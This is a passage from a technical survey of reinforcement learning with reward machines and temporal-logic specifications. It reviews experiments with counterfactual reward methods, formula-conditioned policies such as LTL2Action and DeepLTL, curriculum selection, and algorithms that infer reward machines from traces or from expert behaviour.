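The convergence proofs for CRM don't establish how many steps learning takes or how well the method works with a neural network instead of a table. Simulation experiments can address both questions. In the experiments below, researchers fix the specifications, or a program that generates them, before training starts. The simulator supplies correct labels, and the specification determines the score. Such experiments can show how much faster an agent learns when the machine and labels are right, but not how often designers write the wrong machine or how well an agent performs when a detector mislabels a storeroom as the office.

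### Grid worlds

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning on the product MDP with CRM, which adds counterfactual experience, and HRM, which learns a separate option for each transition of the reward machine. They ran each method with and without reward shaping. The first experiment used the office environment, with four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol the squares A, B, C and D. All four tasks forbid breaking decorations. The agent moved on to the next task after every episode. They ran each method 60 times independently and scored it by average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1.

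CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally, with ordinary Q-learning far behind. HRM improved fastest at first, but it settled on suboptimal policies and CRM overtook it. We would expect this from the example of the two coffee machines. When the agent had to learn only the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail, CRM still did best, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller. CRM helps more with four tasks because it can use each step to update its estimates for every state of all four reward machines.

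How far HRM appears to fall short depends on the measure. If the optimal policy takes 100 steps and HRM's policy takes 104, HRM scores 0.96 in average reward per step. The 2018 experiments on reward machines instead used discounted return, under which the same policy would score 0.66 with γ = 0.9 and 0.41 with γ = 0.8.

The second grid imitates the game Minecraft. It has ten tasks in which the agent collects raw materials and turns them into objects. To make a bridge, for example, the agent gets iron and wood in either order and then uses a factory. The longest task, getting a gem, takes five events. Toro Icarte and colleagues generated ten random maps and ran each method six times per map. The methods ranked the same as in the office, but the gap was much larger. The only reward comes at the end of a long sequence, and ordinary Q-learning reached it so rarely that they call its use there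 "hopeless".

Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM on both grids, but it didn't help HRM, and in the office it made HRM worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues couldn't explain why. They tried other bonuses and starting values, and HRM did better without shaping under most of them. HRM also had a small advantage from the start, because they left out options that stay in the same machine state or lead to failure.

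### The water world

In the water world, coloured balls bounce around a box, and the agent is a ball that can accelerate in one of four directions. In some of the ten tasks, it must touch balls in a loose order, such as red and then green. In the strictest tasks, it fails if it touches any ball other than the next in the sequence. Because positions and speeds are continuous, a table cannot list them all, so a neural network estimates the values.

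Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method twice on each of ten maps. When one network had to learn all ten tasks, CRM performed best, while HRM again improved quickly at first but finished lower. CRM also reached better policies than the other methods when the agent learned only to touch red, green and blue in strict order. CRM's advantage therefore carried over to a neural network in this test, but 20 runs in one simulated environment don't prove that it holds generally.

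Reward shaping lowered the performance of every method in the ten-task experiment. When the learned values are stored in a table, shaping is equivalent to starting with better values, but this equivalence doesn't hold for a neural network.

QRM, which keeps a separate network for each machine state, performed about as well as CRM. QRM's networks were small, with six layers of 64 units, while CRM's single network needed three layers of 1,024 units to perform similarly. CRM is easier to program because it only requires adding the machine state to each stored example.

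### Two tasks for a simulated cheetah

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM and HRM on two tasks with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. At every step, the agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint, so there are infinitely many possible actions. The baseline was DDPG, a standard neural-network method for continuous actions, trained on the product MDP. CRM and HRM also used DDPG as their underlying learner. The researchers ran each method 20 times on each task.

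The first task is to run from point A to point B and back as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The reward machine gives a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap, minus a small penalty for using large forces. By the end of training, CRM averaged nine laps and HRM about six. DDPG alone was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computing.

The baseline fails because an untrained cheetah almost never completes a lap, so it has almost no reward to learn from. With CRM, a cheetah twitching near A will sometimes cross A while the machine is in the state for the outbound leg to B. The same movement would have completed a lap in the state for the return leg, so CRM stores an example with a reward of 1,000 for that state, and the learner discovers the value of reaching A before it has ever reached B.

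HRM also learns to run, but each of its options ends at the next point, so the agent arrives at full speed, overshoots by a few steps and loses time turning round. CRM's policy takes the next leg into account, so it slows down before the turn.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to favour HRM. The cheetah must pass B, C, D and E and then reach F as soon as possible, and it is rewarded only at F. Counterfactual examples help little, because a cheetah that reaches F has already passed the other points and so receives the reward in its real machine state. HRM's options receive a bonus at every point, so the learner gets feedback long before it reaches F. Running as fast as possible to the next point is also close to the best way of reaching F. HRM learned to reach F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached it in 120 steps in some runs, but was unreliable.

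A designer can use the same reasoning to choose between the methods. CRM is useful when the agent often does by accident what another machine state would reward, and HRM when finishing each stage as fast as possible is also good for the whole task.

### Computing time

CRM and HRM need fewer steps in the environment, but they do more calculation per step. The average running times were as follows.

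| Experiment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
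| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Cheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Cheetah, reaching F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

The overhead is largest when there are many tasks, because both methods generate examples for every state of every task's machine. On the Minecraft-like grid, CRM took about 38 times as long as Q-learning. A graphics processor can handle the extra examples in parallel, which helps explain why the overhead was small or absent when the agent learned a single task in the water world or on the cheetah.

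Whether CRM's extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much time and hardware wear each step involves. In a fast simulator, Q-learning could take many more steps in the time that CRM needs, and on an easy task it might catch up. On a physical robot, steps are slow and wear out the hardware, so the extra computation matters less. On the first cheetah task, DDPG alone didn't learn at all, so the choice hardly arises.

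### Following formulas the agent has never seen

In all of these experiments, the agent trains on the same tasks it later has to perform, and a new task requires new training. Toro Icarte and colleagues listed generalising a policy to unseen reward machines as an open problem. Researchers working with temporal logic had already made progress on the equivalent problem for formulas. They give the policy a description of the task as an extra input, train it on many random tasks and test it on new ones.

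Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use the formula itself as the description and shorten it as the agent makes progress. Their procedure, called progression, takes the current formula and label and returns what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. The rule for "until" is

prog(σ, φ U ψ) = prog(σ, ψ) ∨ ( prog(σ, φ) ∧ (φ U ψ) )

where σ is the label. In words, either ψ holds from this step on, or φ holds at this step and the whole formula still applies at the next one. The coffee task, ¬decoration U (coffee ∧ (¬decoration U office)), progresses like this once a program has simplified the result:

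| Formula before the step | Label | Formula after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole task | empty | the whole task | 0 |
| the whole task | coffee | ¬decoration U office | 0 |
| ¬decoration U office | office | true | 1 |
| either of the two | decoration | false | −1 |

The remaining formula serves the same purpose as the machine state, and Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy that sees it can do as well as one that remembers the whole history. The formula also keeps its meaning across tasks, unlike an index such as u₁. An agent that has learned what ¬decoration U office requires can use that knowledge whenever the same formula remains, whatever came before it.

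LTL2Action represents a formula as a tree, with operators above the parts they apply to. A graph neural network passes information up the tree and produces a vector at the top, which is fed to the policy. The network can first be trained on logic alone, without an environment. In this pretraining, the agent picks a proposition to make true at each step and tries to reduce the formula to "true" as quickly as possible. Pretraining sped up later learning.

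Vaezipoor and colleagues ran their main tests in LetterWorld, a 7 by 7 grid in which 12 letters each appear twice at random positions. In avoidance tasks, the agent must reach letters in order without touching certain others, and there are over 970 million possible tasks. The agent scores 1 for success, −1 for a violation and 0 for running out of time. The researchers tested each agent on new tasks from the training distribution, on sequences up to six letters deep after training on at most three, and on tasks with three parallel parts after training on at most two. They averaged the results over 30 training runs.

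| Agent | New tasks of the training kind | Longer sequences | More parallel parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with progression, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Recurrent network with progression | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Myopic agent | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Recurrent network without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

Progression made the biggest difference. Without it, the network has to track in its own memory which parts of the formula are complete, and it failed on anything longer than the training tasks. The graph network also handled longer tasks much better than a recurrent network, which reads the formula as a string of symbols. A score of 0.64 on tasks with more parallel parts still allows for many failures. If no run timed out, the agent broke the rules in 18% of runs.

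The myopic agent learns only which letters would advance the task, break it or have no effect at the next step. It has the same weakness as HRM, which Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrate with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms contain a blue square, but one also has a green square and the other a red one. If the task is to reach blue and then green, or blue and then red, an agent that considers only the blue square picks the wrong room half of the time.

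Even when the myopic agent succeeds, it takes longer. In tasks that prescribe an order but forbid nothing, the myopic agent and the pretrained graph network both solved every task of the kind used in training, but the myopic agent's average discounted return was 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the graph network. With LetterWorld's discount factor of 0.94, that difference corresponds to roughly three extra steps on a route of about twelve.

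### Reach-avoid sequences

LTL2Action gives a reward only when a formula becomes true or false after finitely many steps, so it provides no useful signal for an endless task such as G F charger ("visit the charger infinitely often"). *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) also handles endless tasks, by describing tasks to the policy as sequences of reach-avoid objectives.

The sequences come from a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for the formula. A program searches the automaton for every path that leads to a loop through an accepting state. Each step on a path becomes two sets of labels. The agent should bring about the labels in the first set, which move the automaton along the path, and avoid those in the second, which would move it elsewhere. For the coffee task, the sequence is to reach coffee and then the office, avoiding decorations in both steps. For an endless task, the program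 repeats the loop a fixed number of times.

The agent trains on random reach-avoid sequences, without formulas. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. The sequences start with a single goal and grow longer, with more to avoid, as the agent improves. When a user supplies a formula, the program lists the sequences that would satisfy it, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose the agent must reach either a green or a yellow zone and never enter a blue one. If blue zones surround the green one, its estimate for the green sequence should be low, so it heads for the yellow one.

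Because the policy sees the whole sequence, it can choose a coffee machine that is farther away but closer to the office. GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that also handles endless tasks, learns to reach one proposition at a time and can't plan in this way. Jackermeier and Abate tested the three methods on 16 complicated formulas in LetterWorld and two continuous environments, ZoneEnv and FlatWorld. They trained each method five times per environment and ran 500 episodes per trained agent. The average success rates over the formulas were:

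| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 formulas) | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv (6 formulas) | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| FlatWorld (5 formulas) | 59% | 58% | 97% |

DeepLTL was also usually faster, averaging about 10 steps in LetterWorld against 17 for GCRL-LTL and 30 for LTL2Action. On one FlatWorld formula, GCRL-LTL averaged 18 steps against DeepLTL's 37, but it completed the task in only 64% of episodes, while DeepLTL nearly always did. These averages include only completed episodes, so a method that completes only the easy cases can appear faster than it is.

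For endless tasks, Jackermeier and Abate counted how many rounds the agent completed in an episode. DeepLTL completed 17.8 rounds and GCRL-LTL 6.7 on one LetterWorld task, and 4.2 and 3.1 respectively on one ZoneEnv task. No simulation can run forever, so these counts don't show that an agent would satisfy the formula. An agent that completes four rounds and then gets stuck would score as well as one that completes four and could continue indefinitely. The training objective also discounts every step, so the agent may give up a little reliability for speed. Jackermeier and Abate accept this trade-off because they consider efficiency important in practice.

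### Newer encodings and a problem with comparisons

DeepLTL has to build an automaton and search it for paths, and automata can grow very quickly with the length of the formula. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) use a newer translation from formulas to automata, which logicians developed for constructing controllers automatically. Each automaton state comes with structured information derived from the formula. The program can build the automaton while the agent acts, and it computes the policy's input from the current state's information. The method covers all of LTL, including endless tasks. Abate and colleagues report that it matches or beats the best existing methods and handles complex formulas on which those methods fail.

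*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) introduces LOTUS, a system that changes how the encoder learns. In LTL2Action, the encoder learns only from corrections passed back by the action-choosing network, which Zhang and colleagues argue makes learning slow and unstable. LOTUS treats the encoder as a policy in its own right. Its state is the current formula, its "action" is the list of numbers it produces, and training makes lists that led to high reward more likely. A second training signal moves the lists for two formulas closer together if the formulas lead to similar rewards and similar remaining tasks, and farther apart otherwise. LOTUS covers only tasks that an agent can complete in finite time.

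Zhang and colleagues retrained the older systems for comparison. These are the average returns in LetterWorld, where "ordered" tasks prescribe an order but forbid nothing:

| Tasks | No formula | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, training kind | −0.05 | 0.97 | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| Avoidance, longer | −0.05 | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.92 |
| Avoidance, more parallel parts | −0.07 | 0.54 | −0.24 | 0.65 |
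| Ordered, training kind | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordered, longer | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Ordered, more parallel parts | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

LOTUS comes first or joint first in every row. Its lead over LTL2Action is small on avoidance tasks like those in training and larger on ordered tasks that go beyond those in training. A perfect score on ordered tasks like those in training is no evidence that an agent understands formulas, because the agent in the first column scores 0.99 on them without ever seeing the formula. Nothing is forbidden in these tasks, so it can keep visiting letters until the right ones have come up in the right order.

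The DeepLTL column is harder to accept because its score on avoidance tasks is no better than that of the agent without a formula, whereas Jackermeier and Abate found that DeepLTL clearly outperformed LTL2Action on random reach-avoid tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that obstacles disrupt DeepLTL's gradually harder training sequences. LTL2Action also does worse in their experiments, scoring 0.61 on longer ordered tasks compared with 0.98 in the original paper. Differences in task settings or tuning could explain both gaps. Each system wins the comparison its own developers ran, so the published results are better evidence for the general approach than for any ranking of the systems.

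### Choosing tasks to train on

Every letter appears in every LetterWorld grid, so most random tasks are possible. In a richer world, a random task is often impossible in a random environment, such as opening a red door where there are no doors. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) studied this problem using reward machines as tasks in Minigrid, a simulated building with rooms, keys, balls and doors. A graph neural network encodes the machine, so a single policy can follow machines it hasn't seen. When they sampled machines and buildings independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable.

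Their system, ATLAS, selects pairs by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's current return. Regret is zero for an impossible pair, because no agent can get any return on it, and for a pair that the agent has mastered. Pairs with high regret are therefore possible but still difficult. The best possible return is unknown, so ATLAS uses the highest return the agent has achieved so far on that pair. As a result, ATLAS can't distinguish a solvable pair that the agent has never solved from an impossible one, and the agent has to work its way up from easier pairs.

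One version of ATLAS stores high-regret pairs and trains only on those. Another also edits stored pairs, for example by moving a key, adding a room or adding a state to the machine. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared both versions with training on random pairs, using 150 hand-made test problems. In one problem, the agent has to face a square, but unlocking the blue door that hides one of the squares makes the problem unsolvable.

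Random training solved almost nothing. Both versions of ATLAS did far better, and by the end nearly all the pairs in their stores were solvable. Editing sped up early learning but made little difference to the final result on the hand-made tests. It also worked when starting from one room, one object and a machine with a single transition, which suggests that a designer doesn't need to start with a varied set of tasks. But the edits have to be substantial. Performance fell by about 40% with one edit at a time instead of seven to ten.

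Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then built each task only from objects present in the building, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Random training now matched ATLAS, at about 92% on the test problems, while ATLAS improved by only 1 to 3%. They suspect that earlier work on unseen formulas succeeded with random training because its environments made nearly every task possible. When the training machines offered several routes to success instead of a single sequence, ATLAS's success rate on the test problems dropped by about 35%.

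### Exploration and memory

An agent with a limited view may have to remember facts about its surroundings as well as its progress in the task. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, examined when the reward helps an agent learn to do this. They tested five neural networks with different kinds of memory and one without any. Some agents also received an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for observations that were new in the current episode. The researchers ran every combination ten times. They used reward machines only to analyse what agents could learn from each reward, so the agents didn't see a machine state.

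In the first environment, the agent must follow an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same, so a good agent remembers where it went wrong. A correct reward machine for this task needs just one ordinary state, with a reward of 1 at the goal, and records nothing about the path. Without a bonus, the networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20% of episodes. A bonus leads the agent to find the path, but the agent still has to remember it, so the effect varied by network. One of the bonuses raised the best network from 17% to 63%, but it raised an LSTM, a widely used older design, only from 14% to 17%. The network without memory fell from 6% to almost zero.

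In the second environment, an object near the start tells the agent which way to turn at a distant junction. Here the machine's state does record the object, because the reward depends on it. Three of the networks did no better than chance without a bonus and reached 91 to 98% with one. They could easily remember one object once the bonus led the agent to look at it. In the third environment, the agent receives ten symbols on a fixed schedule and has to repeat them in reverse order. It has nothing to explore, and the bonus made almost no difference.

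Malegaonkar and colleagues call a reward structurally sparse if some machine can reproduce it without recording everything the agent needs to predict what comes next. The invisible path fits this definition, but the list of symbols doesn't. The definition only partly explains the results. Because many stretches of corridor look alike, the junction task also counts as structurally sparse until they simplify its observations. Their explanation of why the bonus acts differently in the first two environments is based on the experiments, and they don't prove it.

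They also ran tests that changed only the reward on the invisible path. A reward of 0.1 for each new step along the path raised one network, RetNet, from 16% to 75% without any bonus, and adding the bonus then lowered it to 61%. When the reward came about as often but for re-entering squares the agent already knew, every network with memory fell to between 2% and 7%. Frequent reward therefore isn't enough, and it has to be given for what the agent needs to remember.

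The most striking change was a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, in episodes of 128 steps. A perfect agent never incurs the penalty, so the optimal policy stays the same, but every network's success rate fell to zero. The agents learned to stay on known safe squares until time ran out. Adding either of two exploration bonuses brought the two best networks back to between 55% and 59%, even though one bonus was less than a third of the penalty.

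Designers of reward machines face the same risk when they attach a small penalty to a harmless mistake. Even if they prove that the optimal policy is unchanged, the agent may never attempt the task. A comparable penalty did not have this effect in the junction task, because the agent had no state in which it could wait without being penalized.

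## Experiments in which the agent learns the machine

In the experiments described so far, the specification existed before training began. Often, though, the environment gives rewards but nobody has written down the rule behind them. Several groups have therefore had agents learn the reward machine from experience. Most of these experiments still give the agent correct labels, and the researchers know the true machine, so they can compare it with the learned one.

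### The smallest machine that fits

Each run produces a trace, which consists of a sequence of labels and a sequence of rewards. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) define the learning problem as finding a machine with as few states as possible that outputs exactly the rewards observed in a finite set of traces. Without the requirement to minimize states, a machine could fit the traces by using a separate state for every point in every trace, but it would predict nothing about new runs.

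Suppose an agent can deliver coffee repeatedly and has made three short runs. To keep the example small, there are no decorations, and the table omits steps with an empty label.

| Trace | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | office | 0 |
| 2 | coffee, office, office | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 |

A machine with one state has to give the same reward for "office" every time, but the first visit to the office earns 0 in trace 1 and 1 in trace 2. Two states are enough. In trace 1, "office" earns 0 in the initial state u₀, so coffee must lead to a different state, u₁, where "office" earns 1. The second office visit in trace 2 earns 0, so delivery must lead back to u₀. Trace 3 shows that a second coffee leaves the machine in u₁.

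This fixes everything except where "office" leads from u₀, because no trace continues after that step. If the machine stays in u₀, it is the intended one. If it moves to u₁, it will reward an agent that visits the office twice and never fetches coffee. A machine with two states and two labels can have 16 sets of transitions, and only these two fit the traces. A fourth run, with two office visits and no coffee, would show which is correct.

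Checking every possible machine soon becomes impractical, since a machine with ten states and four labels has 10⁴⁰ possible transition tables. Deciding whether any machine with at most k states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues describe a search that uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions. The variables stand for possible transitions, such as "coffee leads from state 1 to state 2", and the conditions require the machine to reproduce every trace. The search starts with one state and adds another each time the solver finds no solution.

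A faster method starts from a machine that is too large. It arranges the traces in a tree with one state for each distinct beginning of a trace, which gives seven states here. It then tries to merge states, keeping a merge only if the machine still reproduces all the rewards. The running time is polynomial in the size of the traces, but the result may not be the smallest machine.

### Revising the machine after a wrong prediction

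Xu and colleagues combine this search with training in a method called JIRP:

1. Start with a guess at the machine and train on it with QRM, recording the labels and the rewards that the environment pays.
2. If the rewards in an episode differ from those the machine predicts, save the trace as a counterexample.
3. Find the smallest machine that reproduces all saved counterexamples.
4. Reset the value tables and continue training with the new machine.

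In the experiments, the agent collected counterexamples for 30 or 100 episodes before searching for a new machine. It copied value tables from the old machine to the new one for states that behave identically in both, and it used the merging method instead of the SAT solver.

With the exact search, the agent provably converges with probability 1 to an optimal policy if episodes are long enough. For an environment with n states and a true machine with m states, 2ⁿ⁺¹(m + 1) − 1 steps are sufficient. For the office, with 108 squares and a two-state machine, this is about 2 × 10³³ steps. The office episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the proof doesn't cover the experiments. It doesn't cover the merging method either.

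JIRP learned faster than two other methods in three simulated tasks. In the first, a car has to reach a destination while obeying traffic rules. It must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on an ordinary road, and must not stop on a priority road. JIRP found optimal policies within 100,000 steps, while the other methods still earned almost no reward after two million. In the office task, JIRP needed 150,000 steps, and the others had reached 60% of the best possible reward after 200,000. In the Minecraft-like grid, it needed 400,000, and the others had reached 50% after 600,000. One of the other methods was Q-learning with an extra bit for each label to record whether the agent had encountered it. These bits don't record order or repetition, so this method could hardly have learned to stop once at every intersection.

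A learned machine can match every observed reward and still miss a safety condition. Suppose a run of the coffee task ends as soon as the agent breaks a decoration. The trace is then coffee followed by decoration, with a reward of 0 at each step, and a machine that ignores decorations reproduces it. The agent can still learn to avoid decorations, because it earns no reward after a run ends, but a person reading the machine would find no rule about them. If the run instead continued to the office and earned nothing there, the machine would need the rule to match the trace.

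*Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that sorts the agent's runs into those that reached the goal, those that hit a dead end and those that did neither. A logic-programming system searches for an automaton that classifies all of them correctly, and searches again whenever the agent produces a run that the current automaton misclassifies. On grid worlds, agents that learned the automaton performed about as well as agents that were given it from the start.

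### Asking for the missing runs

JIRP relies on counterexamples that turn up during training. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the agent instead looks for informative runs. The method builds on L*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. Membership queries check whether a particular sequence is possible, and equivalence queries check whether the current automaton is correct.

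Here the agent must answer the queries through its own exploration. In the coffee example, a membership query might be whether two office visits without coffee receive rewards of 0 and 0. The program builds a temporary reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for each label in the requested order, and the agent trains on this machine until it produces the sequence. If the environment's rewards match the query, the answer is yes, which rules out the machine that rewards two office visits. If the agent hasn't produced the sequence after 500 episodes, the program records a provisional no and corrects it if the sequence occurs later. For an equivalence query, the agent trains on the current machine until a run contradicts it.

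L* keeps the answers in a table with prefixes of sequences as rows and possible continuations as columns. Two prefixes belong to the same state if their rows are identical. When extending a prefix produces a row that matches no other, L* adds a state.

Xu and colleagues compared this method with JIRP, using the SAT solver, on five tasks. The table shows the average number of training steps each method needed to reach an optimal policy.

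| Task | Steps allowed | With queries | JIRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: a, b, a, c | 1 million | 0.2 million | not reached |
| Office: b, c, a, repeated | 2 million | 1.8 million | not reached |
| Office: c, b, a, b, c, a | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
| Minecraft-like grid: hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | not reached |
| Minecraft-like grid: spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | not reached |

Queries helped on every task, but how much they helped is uncertain. JIRP succeeded on the task with the highest limit, so it might have succeeded on others with more time. Xu and colleagues report a smallest improvement of 88.8%, but taking 4.0 million steps instead of 4.5 million saves about 11%.

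### When the machine has to serve as memory

In all these tasks, the agent sees the full state of the environment and only the reward depends on the past. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) considers agents that see only part of their surroundings. In its cookie world, three rooms open onto a hallway, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the yellow room makes a cookie appear in either the red or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again.

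The smallest machine that reproduces these rewards has one state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the label includes "cookie eaten". It doesn't help the agent find the cookie, because it doesn't record where the cookie could be. An agent that has just found the red room empty needs to remember that the cookie must be in the blue one. A machine with four states can record this: no cookie, cookie in one of the two rooms, cookie in the red room, and cookie in the blue room.

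Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore look for the machine that best predicts which labels can come next. For each machine state u and label l, the program collects the set N(u, l) of all labels that have followed l in that state. It then chooses the machine, with up to a fixed number of states, that minimises

the sum over all steps of log |N(u, l)|

where |N(u, l)| is the number of labels in the set. Suppose the agent is in the hallway. If the machine has only one state, six labels can follow: the hallway, the yellow room, and the red and blue rooms with or without a cookie. A step from there costs log 6, or about 1.79. If the machine state records that the cookie is in the blue room, only four labels can follow, and the step costs log 4, or about 1.39.

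The program uses tabu search to find a good machine. It starts with a random machine and repeatedly moves to the best machine that differs in one transition and that it has not already used. The first search uses traces from 200,000 random steps. Whenever a label appears that the machine had ruled out, the program adds the new trace and searches again. If it finds a better machine, the agent relearns its policy from scratch.

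The method was tested in the cookie world and two others. In the symbol world, a symbol and sometimes an arrow indicate which symbol the agent must visit in another room. In the key world, the agent must fetch two keys, one at a time, to get through two doors. The median of 30 runs came close to the optimum in the cookie and symbol worlds. Three standard methods that use recurrent networks as memory made little progress in any of the three worlds, even though they received the same labels and the comparison used the best of their 30 runs at each point. The search itself took less than two and a half minutes for a million steps of experience, on a computer running 62 processes in parallel.

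Counterfactual experience can teach the agent something false if a step is used to update a machine state in which it could not have happened. For example, the agent could not see a cookie in the red room while in the machine state for "cookie in the blue room". Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore skip the update when the label is not among those possible in that state according to the machine.

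Both the search and this fix depend on which labels can follow, not on how likely they are. In the paper's own counterexample, a force usually drags the agent downwards when it tries to go up, and a button switches the force off. The agent should press the button before going for the cookie. But pressing it changes only the probabilities of the labels that can follow, so nothing in the search favours giving "force off" its own state.

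### Learning from what an expert does

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, show that an expert's actions can reveal much of the machine even when the observer sees no rewards. In the office, an expert on square (4, 6) goes left before it has coffee and down afterwards. Because it acts differently on the same square, the two label histories must have led to different machine states. A SAT solver looks for the smallest machine in which the two histories in every such pair lead to different states. A second program then computes rewards under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

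The method requires the expert's action probabilities for every history up to some length. Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of |S|k² is always enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and k is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For a patrol task with 16 squares and a four-state machine, this gives 256 steps, but six were enough in the experiment. The solver found six machines, identical to the true one except for the names of the three non-initial states. Shehab and colleagues used histories of nine steps when a hallway separated the rooms, which made the agent walk farther between labels.

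Real observers see a limited number of demonstrations, not exact probabilities, so some pairs will look different only by chance. Shehab and colleagues therefore use a solver that can violate some conditions for a penalty. They also applied the method to a robotic arm and to recordings of mice. No true machine is known for the mice, so a good fit can't confirm that they follow the one the program found.

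*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the labels too. The program is given only the squares the expert visits and how it acts, and must group the squares into labels while it builds the machine. On the same patrol task, the program recovered the true machine and the true grouping from histories of nine steps, in 36 versions that differ only in their names. But this took 414 million pairs of histories and nearly 25 gigabytes of memory for a grid of 16 squares.

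The active version starts with the 1,152 candidate machines that fit all histories of up to six steps. It then looks for pairs of longer histories that half the candidates assign to the same machine state and half to different states. If the expert acts differently after the two histories, the candidates that assign them to the same state must be wrong. If it acts the same, no candidates can be ruled out, because an expert can act the same way in different states. With 200 candidates used in each round, 29 of 30 trials narrowed the set to the correct 36 by the time histories reached 13 steps, while choosing pairs at random left 378 on average. Memory for the pairs fell to 0.15 gigabytes, and running time roughly halved to about an hour.

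### Doing without a labelling function

Another way to avoid hand-written labels is to let the machine read the observations directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace the label on each transition with a formula called a guard. In their version of the office, the guard for one room is 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y are the agent's coordinates.

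The learning method follows the same loop as JIRP, but the solver must also find the numbers in the guards. The designer supplies the number of guards per state and a template for them, such as "each coordinate lies between two bounds". The method still needs some prior knowledge, because it can't learn a circular region exactly from rectangular templates.

One test task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the first office, 2 for then reaching a second, and 10 for returning to the start. On a grid, the agent learned an optimal policy and a machine that gives the correct rewards on every possible run. With continuous positions, its policies were good but not optimal, and the bounds it learned were off by up to 0.002. An agent that stops between a learned bound and the true one gets a different reward from the one the machine predicts. Standard deep Q-learning did poorly on the tasks even when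 it was given the last 100 observations.

Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues introduced first-order reward machines (FORMs) in 2025. FORMs keep the labelling function but allow rules about whole sets of objects. If an agent must visit ten yellow squares in any order, an ordinary reward machine needs 1,024 states, one for each combination of squares already visited, whereas a first-order rule can refer to all the yellow squares at once. According to Krug and Neider, FORMs often need fewer states and are therefore faster to learn, but the tests covered only small, discrete environments. They also point out that FORMs can't find numerical bounds, so if a rule depends on whether x lies in some interval, somebody has to specify the interval beforehand.

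### What traces and behaviour leave open

More data would settle the open transition in the coffee example, but some differences between machines never show up in the training environment. The 2018 version of the coffee machine and the later one differ on an office square that contains a decoration. The grid has no such square, so no run on it can reveal which version is correct. In the traffic experiment, JIRP's final machine differed from the true one in this way. The two match on every sequence of labels that can occur on that map, which is all the convergence proof guarantees, but they might differ on another map.

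Learning from behaviour leaves more uncertainty about the machine, because machines that give different rewards can have the same optimal policy. For example, the shaped coffee machine gives a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before getting coffee, but its optimal policy is the same as the original's. An observer who sees only an expert's actions can't tell which of the two machines the expert was trained on.

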